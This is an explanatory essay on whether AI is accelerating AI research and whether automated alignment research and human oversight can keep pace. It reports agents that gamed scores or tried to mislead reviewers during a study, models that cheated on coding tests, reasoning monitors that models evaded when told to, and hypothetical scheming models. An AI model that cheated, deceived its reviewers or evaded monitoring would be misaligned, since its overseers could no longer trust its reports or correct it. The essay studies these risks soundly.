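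The other claim is that automated AI research wouldn't be pivotal even if it came quickly. Narayanan comes closest to holding it. The technology publisher O'Reilly quotes him as saying that recursive self-improvement, if it happened, wouldn't be an exception to the slow pattern of adoption. In his keynote he said that no milestone in a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work. But the keynote claim is about jobs, and people could keep their jobs for years while a company lost control of its models. He and Kapoor also hedge. They concede in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if somebody achieves recursive self-improvement, and in the keynote Narayanan presents their framework as correct "unless and until" something like it intervenes.

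Noah Smith, the economics writer who published Naam's essay, doubts for a different reason that the question matters much in practice. He expects the AI of 2040 to look godlike with or without an intelligence explosion. But the difference matters a lot for the argument about oversight, because fourteen years leave much more time to find and fix faults than one or two would.

Ball belongs with neither group. He thinks strong recursion would be unprecedented and wants laws to keep people in charge of it, which is close to what supporters of the threshold want. His only objection is to the claim that it has already begun.

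Different evidence would count against each claim. If progress at Anthropic went from twice its old pace to ten times, with no comparable increase in computing power, the people who expect no acceleration would have to change their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor would not have to change theirs, because they expect slow effects however quickly capabilities improve. Stronger evidence against their view would be a company losing control of a system it had never released.

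## The argument that AI can speed up oversight and safety research too

The argument about lost time assumes that checking and repairing AI systems will speed up less than building them. Some people accept that automated AI research will be fast and dangerous, but hope to keep up by automating safety research as well.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), thinks there is "a real shot" at safely automating alignment research. He had argued in an earlier essay, *AI for AI safety*, that people should try extremely hard to use AI to work on the alignment problem.

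### Two feedback loops

Carlsmith set out a simple model in a talk at Anthropic in April 2025, *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*. A developer has a "capability frontier", the most powerful system it has built, and a "safety range", the level of capability it knows how to make safe. The developer has to keep the frontier inside the range all the way to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person.

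AI can speed up both capabilities and safety work. In the capability loop, better AI systems build still better ones. In the safety loop, better AI systems do more alignment research and help people assess risks, coordinate and govern. The safety loop has to outpace the capability loop or hold it back. If companies automate only the capability loop, Carlsmith expects people to run out of time, unless the safety problem turns out to be easy or companies slow down a great deal.

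AI labour can speed up both safety research and capability research, but capability research also improves that labour. The first systems good enough to transform safety research will probably be good enough to speed up capability research too, so a company has to decide how to divide them between the two.

Carlsmith's hope depends on a window he calls the "sweet spot", in which AI systems can do a lot of useful safety research but can't cause a catastrophe, even by using what their own research makes possible. In principle, the window could include models that are "scheming", or secretly working against their developers to gain power, if people could check the work thoroughly and block every route to serious harm. He finds this frightening. He thinks a developer in that position should first look for another plan, and should rely on such models only until it can rule out scheming.

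His milestone is an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), a term he adapts from the alignment researcher Jan Leike. It means AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. Building one can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence, because an aligned superintelligence would count as one. So if people could align a superintelligence by themselves, they could also build an alignment MVP first and get much faster help with the rest, while continuing to check its work.

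Carlsmith also expects that any AI capable of causing a loss of control could do this research. If so, someone will probably have an AI that can do it before control is lost, and the difficulty will be getting the AI to do the work honestly and well. A company could still start too late or give the work too few chips and staff, so he also wants companies to be able to slow down.

### Which safety research can people check?

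A task is much easier to automate if someone can tell whether the AI did it well. Carlsmith sorts research by how people judge it. They can judge some work by a number, such as a model's score on a coding test. Much of science is harder to judge because people have to interpret experiments, but they can test an interpretation by making new predictions. He thinks a lot of alignment research is of this second kind. It also has advantages over other sciences, since researchers can read and change anything inside a model, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain.

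What he calls conceptual research is the hardest work to judge. An example is an overall argument that a new kind of model is safe to use, which nobody wants to test by letting it fail. People can judge such an argument only by thinking and debating, and their record in fields that work this way, such as philosophy and futurism, isn't encouraging.

He plans to automate the experimental work first and then use it to improve how everything else is checked. Automated researchers could run huge numbers of experiments on "scalable oversight", in which AI helps people judge work they couldn't judge alone. They could also study how models behave when nobody can check the answers.

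Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that automating alignment research could go badly wrong even if no model is scheming. They worry that automated researchers could produce a convincing but mistaken safety assessment, leading a laboratory to believe it has solved the alignment problem.

Researchers can become overconfident that a model is safe by counting the same evidence several times. Suppose that each of four tests would miss a dangerous model one time in ten. If their mistakes are independent, all four will miss it one time in 10,000. But if they rely on the same wrong assumption, they could all miss it as often as one time in ten. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI-generated research to make this problem worse, because copies of one model share the same training and therefore many of the same blind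 spots.

AI may also make different mistakes from humans. In one example, a research agent puts a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", where the model being tested could see the name. A reviewer might not think to look for that. Training that rewards research for impressing human judges also tends to leave in the errors those judges can't see.

Most sciences recover from bad judgement because later results expose it. Bowkis and colleagues point out that in AI safety research, the later result might be a misaligned model already in use. Their argument applies mainly to work without clear standards, and leaves open how well AI can do safety research that people know how to score.

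### Ten failures and how to score them

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested this argument in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Kirchner works at Anthropic, and Chen was in its fellowship programme. The three researchers chose ten known faults in language models.

| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives way to a user's mistaken belief |
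| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in material it is processing |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert steps to gain an unneeded advantage |
| Deception | Under pressure, states what it knows to be false |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
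| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

For each failure, five AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix a small, openly available model. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. It then trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, received a score and tried again. The agents could see one another's results and worked for up to 48 hours. They weren't allowed to use test data or to have the small model imitate a stronger one.

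Three to five benchmarks defined the score for each failure. On each, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method had closed:

gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

A model that went from 0.4 to 0.7 would close half the gap. The overall score was the geometric mean of the benchmark results, which multiplies n results together and takes the nth root. If a method closed half the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on a third, an ordinary average would give it 0.33, but the geometric mean gives it zero. The agents therefore had to improve the model's results on every benchmark. A method also failed if it made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

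Scores rose for all ten failures. In each case, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They mostly reduced the bad behaviour in Petri, an automated audit that puts a model through simulated conversations. Chen and colleagues had not used Petri to choose the methods.

The improvements were often partial. In some comparison runs on sycophancy, the complete system closed less than a third of the gap. When agents had only one benchmark to improve, their gains didn't carry over to other tests, so the success depended on people having already built several good measures of the same fault.

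### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people to propose methods for seven of the ten failures. On average they had two and a half years' experience in AI safety, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The team then carried out the 30 proposed ideas and scored them the same way it scored the agents' methods.

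The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On three of the seven, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while the human researchers received $150 an hour.

Chen and colleagues say they don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the agents could repeatedly revise their ideas after seeing a score and the people couldn't. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods. Scores vary a little by chance, so the highest one probably somewhat overstates how good that method is. The people they recruited may also not have been the strongest in the field. The comparison shows that a cheap search with many scored attempts can beat a single well-informed guess, but human researchers can normally make more than one.

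In a second comparison, the team started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30, and the two groups did about equally well. The agents didn't seem to need an experienced person to suggest a promising direction, at least on problems with a score attached. Chen and colleagues suggest that people should choose or build the benchmarks, let AI search for methods, and then refine the most promising ones.

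### What the study leaves untested

In most of the study, a strong model improved much weaker ones. Companies will more often need a weaker model to improve a stronger one, so Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, with some 2,400 training examples, Sonnet raised Opus's alignment score to 65%. The released version of Opus, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

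That is impressively close, but Petri supplied both the target and the final score this time, so the check was less independent. The early version had also already received some alignment training. The result covers only the ten failures and does not show whether models would pass on their own alignment to successors.

The study didn't test whether the fixes survive extensive further training on other tasks, or whether they damage abilities that nobody measured. More importantly, the agents worked only on faults that people had already found and knew how to measure, whereas a new or rare fault has no benchmark. Some faults might appear only when a model works alone for days, and then a single trial would take far longer than half an hour of training. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could then improve more slowly than capability.

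The agents sometimes cheated. A monitor, also running on Opus 4.8, flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). Most of these resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a lucky score, and a few tried to mislead the reviewer that approved their plans. None of the methods reported as best came from a flagged attempt. But the 2.4% counts only the cheating the monitor caught, and the agents weren't trying hard to hide it. Bowkis and colleagues note that on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time.

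### Does capability research speed up more?

Lermen argues in his talk that AI will speed up capability research much more than alignment research. A model needs ability to solve a hard mathematical problem, but if it recognises an alignment test, it can give the answer people want to hear. Researchers also disagree about what alignment means, for example about what a model should do when its principles conflict. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Can we safely automate alignment research* adds that a company can ultimately judge its capability research by revenue and try again if a project fails.

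Both points are about measurement, and Chen and colleagues' results show that they don't apply to all safety research. Companies also can't easily measure everything that matters in capability research, such as whether a researcher chose a good question. Carlsmith points out that cheating and flattery by AI would slow capability research too, so companies have a commercial reason to solve part of the problem. But a cheating model may only ruin a training run in capability research, whereas in alignment research it could lead a company to trust a dangerous system.

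The claim is therefore easier to assess in terms of how much of each kind of research AI can speed up. Suppose AI makes research ten times as fast wherever it can score the results, and that it can do so for 95% of capability research but only half of safety research. By Amdahl's law, capability research would become 6.9 times as fast and safety research only 1.8 times. Nobody knows the real shares. If they were equal, most but not all of the asymmetry would disappear. Lermen also expects companies to give capability research most of the chips because it is more profitable, and they might do that even if both kinds of research were equally easy to measure.

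Two people in Lermen's audience suggested ways he could be wrong. One pointed out that far fewer people work on alignment than on capabilities, so the same AI help might speed up the smaller group more. The other thought that some basic problems in alignment theory might be hard mainly because people aren't good enough at mathematics. Lermen considers both possible but unlikely.

The second suggestion may soon be tested, because AI is becoming very good at mathematics. In November 2026, thezvi mentioned a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, produced with Claude in a form that a computer can check. If a lack of mathematical ability is the main obstacle to alignment theory, the field should start to progress quickly. Carlsmith gives a reason to doubt that this is the main obstacle. He thinks that when conceptual alignment research uses mathematics, the real contribution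 is usually to capture something important in the formal system, and a computer can't check whether it does.

The best evidence against the asymmetry claim for practical safety work would be records of how quickly a laboratory fixes new faults. It could measure the time from discovering a fault to having a fix that passes tests written afterwards by other people. If that time fell as fast as capability research sped up, Lermen would be wrong about this kind of work. Conceptual work would need a different test. Someone could plant faults in some models in a set and ask automated researchers which models were safe, without giving them a benchmark. The claim would look much weaker if their answers improved as quickly as their coding.

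### Models' written reasoning as a source of evidence

Chen and colleagues' monitor looked for cheating partly by reading the agents' "chain of thought", the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Companies also rely on this kind of monitoring, which is one of the main ways AI can help people oversee other AI. In mid-2025, several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a paper calling it valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*.

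A year later, OpenAI found that written reasoning was a substantially less dependable guide to behaviour in GPT-6 Astra than in earlier models. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says this finding came largely from tests in which staff told the model to evade monitoring. It also reports that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. The tests therefore showed what the model could do when asked, and are weaker evidence about what it does in ordinary work.

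Mowshowitz thinks that OpenAI has no apparent plan to reverse the decline, which continued with GPT-6.2 Astra, and that this kind of monitoring will soon have little value where it matters most. He accepts that, for now, monitors with access to both a model's reasoning and its actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage. But the trend is evidence against the hope that oversight will improve along with the models, because an existing method of oversight has become less reliable with a more capable model.

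### Keeping people's understanding in step

Even good automated oversight leaves open how much the people in charge need to understand. Bodkin and colleagues take up the "Cognitive Integrity Threshold", which Lin and colleagues proposed in a 2026 paper. The threshold is the minimum understanding people need for their oversight to be meaningful, because a person who approves work without following it isn't really checking it. Lin and colleagues would test people's understanding by regularly asking them to explain the work without AI help.

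There are signs that human understanding is declining. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." They also cite randomised experiments in which programmers who learned a new tool with AI help understood it less well. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes the demanding job of the overseer, who has to use an AI agent to get work done, approve its actions, judge whether they are safe and foresee their consequences.

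Bodkin and colleagues measured human reviewers' attention by looking at code reviews in openly published AI projects. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, regular contributors' code output rose by a median of 183%. Human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of the earlier rate for code that showed signs of AI use, and to 46% for other code. Since output nearly tripled, reviewers may have been writing about as many comments as before, but each line would still have received less attention. Leading laboratories may differ from open projects, though, and a comment is only a rough sign of understanding.

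Their remedy is the comprehension audit, which resembles an oral examination. Independent experts choose and study a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to a training method, then call in the people responsible at short notice. In a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, those people explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display documents but not to answer questions. Nobody has to know everything, as long as someone on the team understands each important part.

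The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. If the team fails, the company must stop work on that contribution and hold back any system that depends on it until the team has fixed the shortfall. After repeated failures, a whole unit can lose its permission to release systems, and the company can be forced to withdraw earlier releases. Individuals are not punished, so that they have less reason to bluff.

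A small number of audits can reveal a general loss of understanding. If staff don't adequately understand a quarter of the work, 17 audits chosen at random have a

1 − 0.75^17 ≈ 99%

chance of finding at least one failure. If the share is only 5%, it takes 90 audits. These numbers stay almost the same however much work the laboratory produces, which is a real advantage when AI multiplies its output. But the audits would miss most individual gaps, and passing them would still require people to understand all of the important work. At ten times the pace, they would have to learn much faster, divide the work among more people or slow the research down. Bodkin and colleagues want the audits to act as a brake in that situation, which makes them costly for a company in a race.

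The standard also exempts staff from explaining why a model behaves as it does beyond what the industry already understands, because nobody could pass otherwise. A team could therefore know its code and experiments thoroughly, pass the audit and still train a model with a dangerous disposition. The audits could catch a bug in a scoring program that nobody had read, but alignment research would still be needed to find out what the model had learned from it.

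No leading laboratory has yet tried a comprehension audit. Outside evaluators would need access like that of the laboratory's own employees to conduct one. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give outside evaluators such access, but neither has agreed to let anyone test its researchers' understanding.

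## Whether AI research can sustain its own acceleration

How much oversight would have to speed up depends on how long AI research keeps accelerating. A laboratory could adjust to research that doubles in pace and then holds steady. But if every improvement brought the next one sooner, the people checking the work would have to keep getting faster. Economists have an equation that distinguishes these cases, and since 2025 several groups have tried to estimate its parameters.

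### When each improvement brings the next one sooner

Let A be the quality of a laboratory's AI software, for example how much useful work a given set of chips can do with it. Let R be the research effort that goes into improving it. Then

dA/dt = c · R^λ · A^(1−β).

The left side is the speed at which quality rises, and c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much the speed increases when more people or AI systems work in parallel. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the speed. Researchers duplicating one another's work lowers λ. If λ is 0.5, doubling the effort multiplies the speed by only 2^0.5, or about 1.4.

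The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder good ideas become to find as quality, A, rises. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the percentage growth rate, c · R^λ · A^(−β). If β is 1, this rate halves each time quality doubles, unless the laboratory puts in more effort. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that steady progress in industries from farming to semiconductors has required more and more research.

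Full automation changes this because better software then supplies more researchers. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed set of chips. When the software becomes twice as efficient, those chips can run twice as many automated researchers, so R is proportional to A. Putting that into the growth rate gives

growth rate = constant × A^(λ−β),

which rises with A only if λ is larger than β. Researchers usually write this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* puts it as a question: if research effort doubles and the number of chips stays the same, does the quality of the algorithms at least double?

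The table shows how many months each successive doubling of quality would take. The first takes 4.5 months in every row, which is roughly the recent doubling time from software improvements alone, according to Chan and colleagues.

| λ | β | r | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 4.5 | 5.9 | 7.8 | 10.3 | 13.6 | 42 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 22.5 |
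| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 4.5 | 3.4 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 14 |

Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before, or 76% as long in the bottom row. Chan and colleagues use that row's values to estimate a tenfold pace after about a year and a half.

The λ in that row is surprisingly high. At that value, doubling the effort makes progress about 2.6 (2^1.4) times as fast, although the same paper lists duplicated work as a reason to expect diminishing returns. If λ were 1 and r stayed at 1.39, β would be 0.72, and progress would take about 23 months to reach the tenfold pace. Whether progress accelerates depends on r, but how quickly it accelerates depends on λ and β separately.

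With the values in the bottom row, infinitely many doublings would fit into 19 months, which is impossible. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that such models break down at the extremes, because researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and hardware speed is limited. The breakdown could come as early as the third doubling, which would take 2.6 months, because a leading training run can take three months or more. A company might avoid this delay by repeatedly improving one AI model after its main training, but nobody knows how much progress that would allow.

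R is also only clearly proportional to A if better software means cheaper copies of the same researcher. If it means smarter researchers, the relationship depends on how many ordinary researchers a smarter one is assumed to be worth. Chan and colleagues assume a simple proportion, which they call potentially questionable. It might understate the effect, since even a huge number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius.

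Whether AI gets cheaper or more capable also matters before research is fully automated. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of interdependent tasks, some of which only people can do. Cheaper AI adds effort on tasks that AI can already do, whereas more capable AI reduces the share of tasks that people still have to do. The model leaves out computing power for experiments.

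### What past progress suggests about r

Researchers estimate r from past growth in effort and software efficiency. If both have grown steadily, r is the number of times efficiency doubled for each doubling of effort. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates r for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. The central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, but they are very uncertain. Of the three 90% ranges, which Chan and colleagues quote, the widest runs from 0.38 to 2.71, and only one lies entirely above 1.

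The data are also poor. Ho and Whitfill measured effort by counting the people who had published papers in each field, which misses anyone in a neighbouring field whose work also helped. Existing estimates measure efficiency by the computing power needed to train a model to a given level. AI companies were also buying far more chips in those years, so some of the gains credited to better ideas may have depended on the chips, which would make estimates of r too high. But most estimates ignore improvements that developers make after the main training, which would make them too low.

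Forethought published two reports on the subject in 2025. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson found in one that software progress wouldn't accelerate without extra feedback. AI systems that do research would provide such feedback. In the other, Davidson and Thomas Houlden asked how fast and how large a software intelligence explosion would be. 80,000 Hours reports that, as of March 2025, Davidson estimated that AI would most likely make three years of progress in one year, and possibly as many as ten.

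80,000 Hours notes that the number of AI systems a given set of chips can run has been more than tripling every year. If three years of that progress happened in one, a company that started with 10 million digital workers would have about 270 million a year later, and they would also be smarter.

Davidson's central forecast is milder than the tenfold pace in Chan and colleagues' paper, which he co-wrote. One likely reason is that his model includes the limits that eventually stop the loop, whereas the tenfold figure assumes r stays constant.

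### When research also needs chips

So far the equation has treated research as pure thought. In practice researchers also have to run experiments, so R depends on both thinking, L, and the computing power available for experiments, K. A common way to combine them is

R = (γ · K^p + (1 − γ) · L^p)^(1/p), with p = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here γ (gamma) is the weight on computing power, and σ (sigma) measures how easily thought can replace it. When σ is large, a researcher can make up for a missing experiment by designing the others better. When σ is close to zero, every idea needs its own experiment, so extra ideas wait to be tested.

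The next table gives R when the chips stay the same, γ is one half, and both inputs start at 1.

| σ | Ten times the thinking | 100 times | A million times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 250,500 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.0 |
| Near 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

(At σ = 1 the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ), the form of Greenblatt's rough conversion.)

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) derives the condition for acceleration after full automation in each case. If σ is above 1, the condition is still r > 1. If σ is exactly 1, r has to exceed 1/(1 − γ). With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 for labour, this threshold is about 1.8, near the top of the range of central estimates from Ho and Whitfill. If σ is below 1, the chips put a ceiling on R, and acceleration could continue indefinitely only if ideas became easier to find as software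 improved. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because even a fixed team of human researchers would then be enough for an explosion.

Researchers tried to measure σ using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They looked at how much each company changed its mix of chips and staff when the price of one changed relative to the other. Two versions of the calculation gave opposite answers.

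In the first version, K is raw computing power, and the estimate of σ is 2.58, which means cognitive work can easily replace computing power. In the second, K is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models, and the estimate is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which means cognitive work can't replace those experiments at all.

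Both versions start from the fact that wages made up a shrinking share of company spending. One version uses the price of raw computing power, which fell sharply relative to wages, so it looks like companies switched from staff to the cheaper input. The other uses the price of one experiment at nearly the size of the biggest models. Those models grew so quickly that this price rose faster than wages, which suggests that companies spent more on experiments because they couldn't do without them.

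The study can't determine which version is right, and it rests on only 27 observations. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research computing. They took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. A later Epoch AI estimate, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, is that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. The definitions may differ, and a ratio that was wrong by the same factor throughout wouldn't affect σ. But if the ratio changed over the years, both estimates could be off, and Whitfill and Wu warn that the second could be "badly wrong".

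Much depends on whether small experiments can stand in for large ones. Chan and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed. Researchers can already make some predictions about large models from very small ones, but a method that works on a small model may fail on a big one. If automated researchers kept getting better at such predictions, they could test more ideas on the same chips. More efficient training methods wouldn't help in the second version, because they reduce the compute needed for the experiments and for the largest models by the same factor.

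Cunningham and colleagues also discuss research by Hans Gundlach and others, who found that past improvements in algorithms helped large training runs much more than small ones. On a fixed set of chips, new algorithms might therefore add less than they used to. But companies found those algorithms while they were buying more chips every year. If chips ran short, they would have more reason to look for methods that work well on a small scale.

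### How strong the feedback was in 2026

Cunningham and his eight co-authors ask whether AI progress is already feeding on itself. They call an acceleration "self-sustaining" if AI systems are enough to keep it going without any growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. In their simplest calculation, this requires the product of three numbers to exceed 1:

- how much more efficient algorithms become when research effort rises, which is r again, except that effort now includes computing power
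- how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable
- how much more capable AI becomes when its algorithms are more efficient

They set the first number at 1, because research effort and algorithmic efficiency both seem to have tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score, and put the third number at about 6.5. They have almost no direct evidence for the second number. For the acceleration to sustain itself, each extra point on the index would have to make research at least 15% more productive, since 1 × 0.15 × 6.5 is about 1.

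Cunningham and colleagues then compare this with a rough estimate of the actual gain. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). That is less than the required gain, even though Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

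The 15% depends heavily on how fast algorithms have been improving. The estimates they list for leading models range from 2.5-fold to 10-fold a year, partly because some cover only the main training and others cover the whole process. The table varies this rate and keeps the rest of their calculation the same.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | First number (r) | Gain in research needed per point |
|---|---|---|
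| 2.5 times | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3 times | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

In the last row, 9% would be enough, but that is a gain in staff productivity, and research also needs chips. With Greenblatt's exponent, making staff four times as productive multiplies research output by 4^0.55, or about 2.1, which is 5% per point. That is too little in every row, so the conclusion that the feedback wasn't yet strong enough seems reasonable for the period it covers.

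The figure is an average since early 2025, though, and the feedback is probably getting stronger. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, it would have been 19% per point. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Anthropic's staff reported a twelvefold productivity gain to METR in the autumn, which would also give a higher figure. That gain is another self-assessment, however, and applying Greenblatt's exponent reduces it to about 3.9 times.

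In a METR note about the paper, Whitfill and Cunningham (2026) call the calculation "very loose" and a first draft they hope to keep improving. They say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The September 2026 version of the paper still has the 15% and 9% figures, and METR's *Notes*, with entries up to 16 November, list no later revision.

This leaves out the revenue from better AI, which pays for more chips. According to 80,000 Hours, leading companies have been increasing their computing power by 3 to 4 times a year and their revenue by 4 to 5 times. AI progress could therefore speed up even if the software loop were too weak to accelerate it alone. Cunningham and colleagues expect the wider economic loops to be slower.

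### A burst that fades

An acceleration that starts to sustain itself may still not last. AI will probably help more with some parts of training a model than with others, and Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause "growth spurts". If a program uses half of a chip's capacity, for example, AI can at most double its speed by using the rest. Once AI has made the easy parts efficient, the remaining parts limit the overall speed, as in Amdahl's law.

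METR saw something similar when it paid for AI agents to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Returns to spending on human labour fell much more slowly. The experiment covered one narrow task, and the published curve for the agents comes from a single run.

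Even a temporary burst of progress could be a serious problem for oversight. Suppose full automation suddenly multiplies research effort by 100. This isn't an extreme assumption, because Chan and colleagues think one leading developer's chips could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, while such companies employ thousands. With the values in the top row of the first table, where λ is 0.6, β is 1 and r is far below 1, progress immediately becomes 100^0.6, or about 16, times as fast, and then slows down. It returns to the old pace after about 15 months, by which time the laboratory has made as much progress as it would have made in 45 months without automation.

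So progress could run at three times its usual rate for more than a year even if r is low. With a low r, progress would also be fastest at the beginning, when people have the least experience supervising automated researchers. Automation would probably arrive in stages, though, which would make the first jump smaller.

In the earlier example, each month's worth of progress at the old pace introduces one serious fault, and staff fix one fault a month. At those rates, the laboratory introduces 45 faults during those 15 months and fixes 15. When the pace returns to normal, staff can keep up with new faults, but they still have a backlog of 30. The slowdown gives them time to hire more people or improve their tools, but it helps much less if one of the 30 faults is a tendency to resist correction.

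A shortage of chips for experiments would make the burst much weaker. If σ were 0.5, as in the third row of the second table, multiplying the amount of thinking by 100 would not quite double research effort, and progress would initially be only about 1.5 times as fast. For the first year or two after automation, σ may therefore matter more than r.

Measuring σ may therefore do more than any other measurement to narrow the dispute. Historical data may never settle its value, because staff, chips and model size all grew together. A laboratory could instead run an experiment that gives research teams the same chips but randomly chosen amounts of AI labour, then checks whether the improvements they find still work in a near-full-sized training run. If teams with ten times the AI labour found several times as much improvement, a shortage of chips would be a weak reason to expect a slow takeoff.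 If they found hardly any more, forecasts of a tenfold pace on fixed hardware would be hard to defend.

Such an experiment would be expensive, and only a few companies could do it. As a much cheaper version, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Their answers would be guesses, but from people who decide every week whether to spend on staff or chips. Companies could also publish how they divide their research budgets between staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on the last of these.

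## How much AI has accelerated AI research so far

Forecasting how strong the feedback will become requires an estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research today. Most figures come from companies reporting on themselves. The main outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the extra speed came from AI. METR was very unsure of both findings, and readers can check only part of the evidence.

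### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to the passages thezvi quotes from the report, they saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training and efficiency, staff numbers, internal surveys, counts of code and spending on AI agents. They also interviewed about 15 people. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive, and the interviews excluded some topics.

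METR's team worked from records and conversations. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it had to take Anthropic's scores for them as given.

Anthropic also had the right to remove non-public information before publication, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and disclose whether they depended on the redacted material. In the post reproduced by ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but says the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would make the risks worse. That is a sensible reason to hide training methods, but outsiders can't tell whether it justifies all of the redactions.

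According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic also called off a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion. The result would have helped judge whether oversight is getting its share of the gains.

METR took no payment for the work, though Anthropic provided free use of its models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. As thezvi points out, the team also hadn't expected to find much acceleration, which counts in METR's favour. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

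### From benchmark scores to a pace

The published part of the measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index places models and benchmarks on the same scale. In the usual form of this method, a model of ability a, taking a benchmark of difficulty d, has an expected score of

1 / (1 + e^(−s(a − d))),

where s measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If s is 0.1, a model 10 points above the difficulty scores 73%, one 20 points above scores 88%, and one 30 points above scores 95%. The index can therefore compare two models that never took the same test. But near the top of a benchmark, a big difference in ability produces only a small difference in score, so the index becomes less reliable as models saturate the tests.

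Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to the notes in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. To look for an acceleration, analysts fit two straight lines to the scores over time and divide the later line's slope by the earlier one's. If a company's scores rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and 19 points a year afterwards, the ratio would be 1.9.

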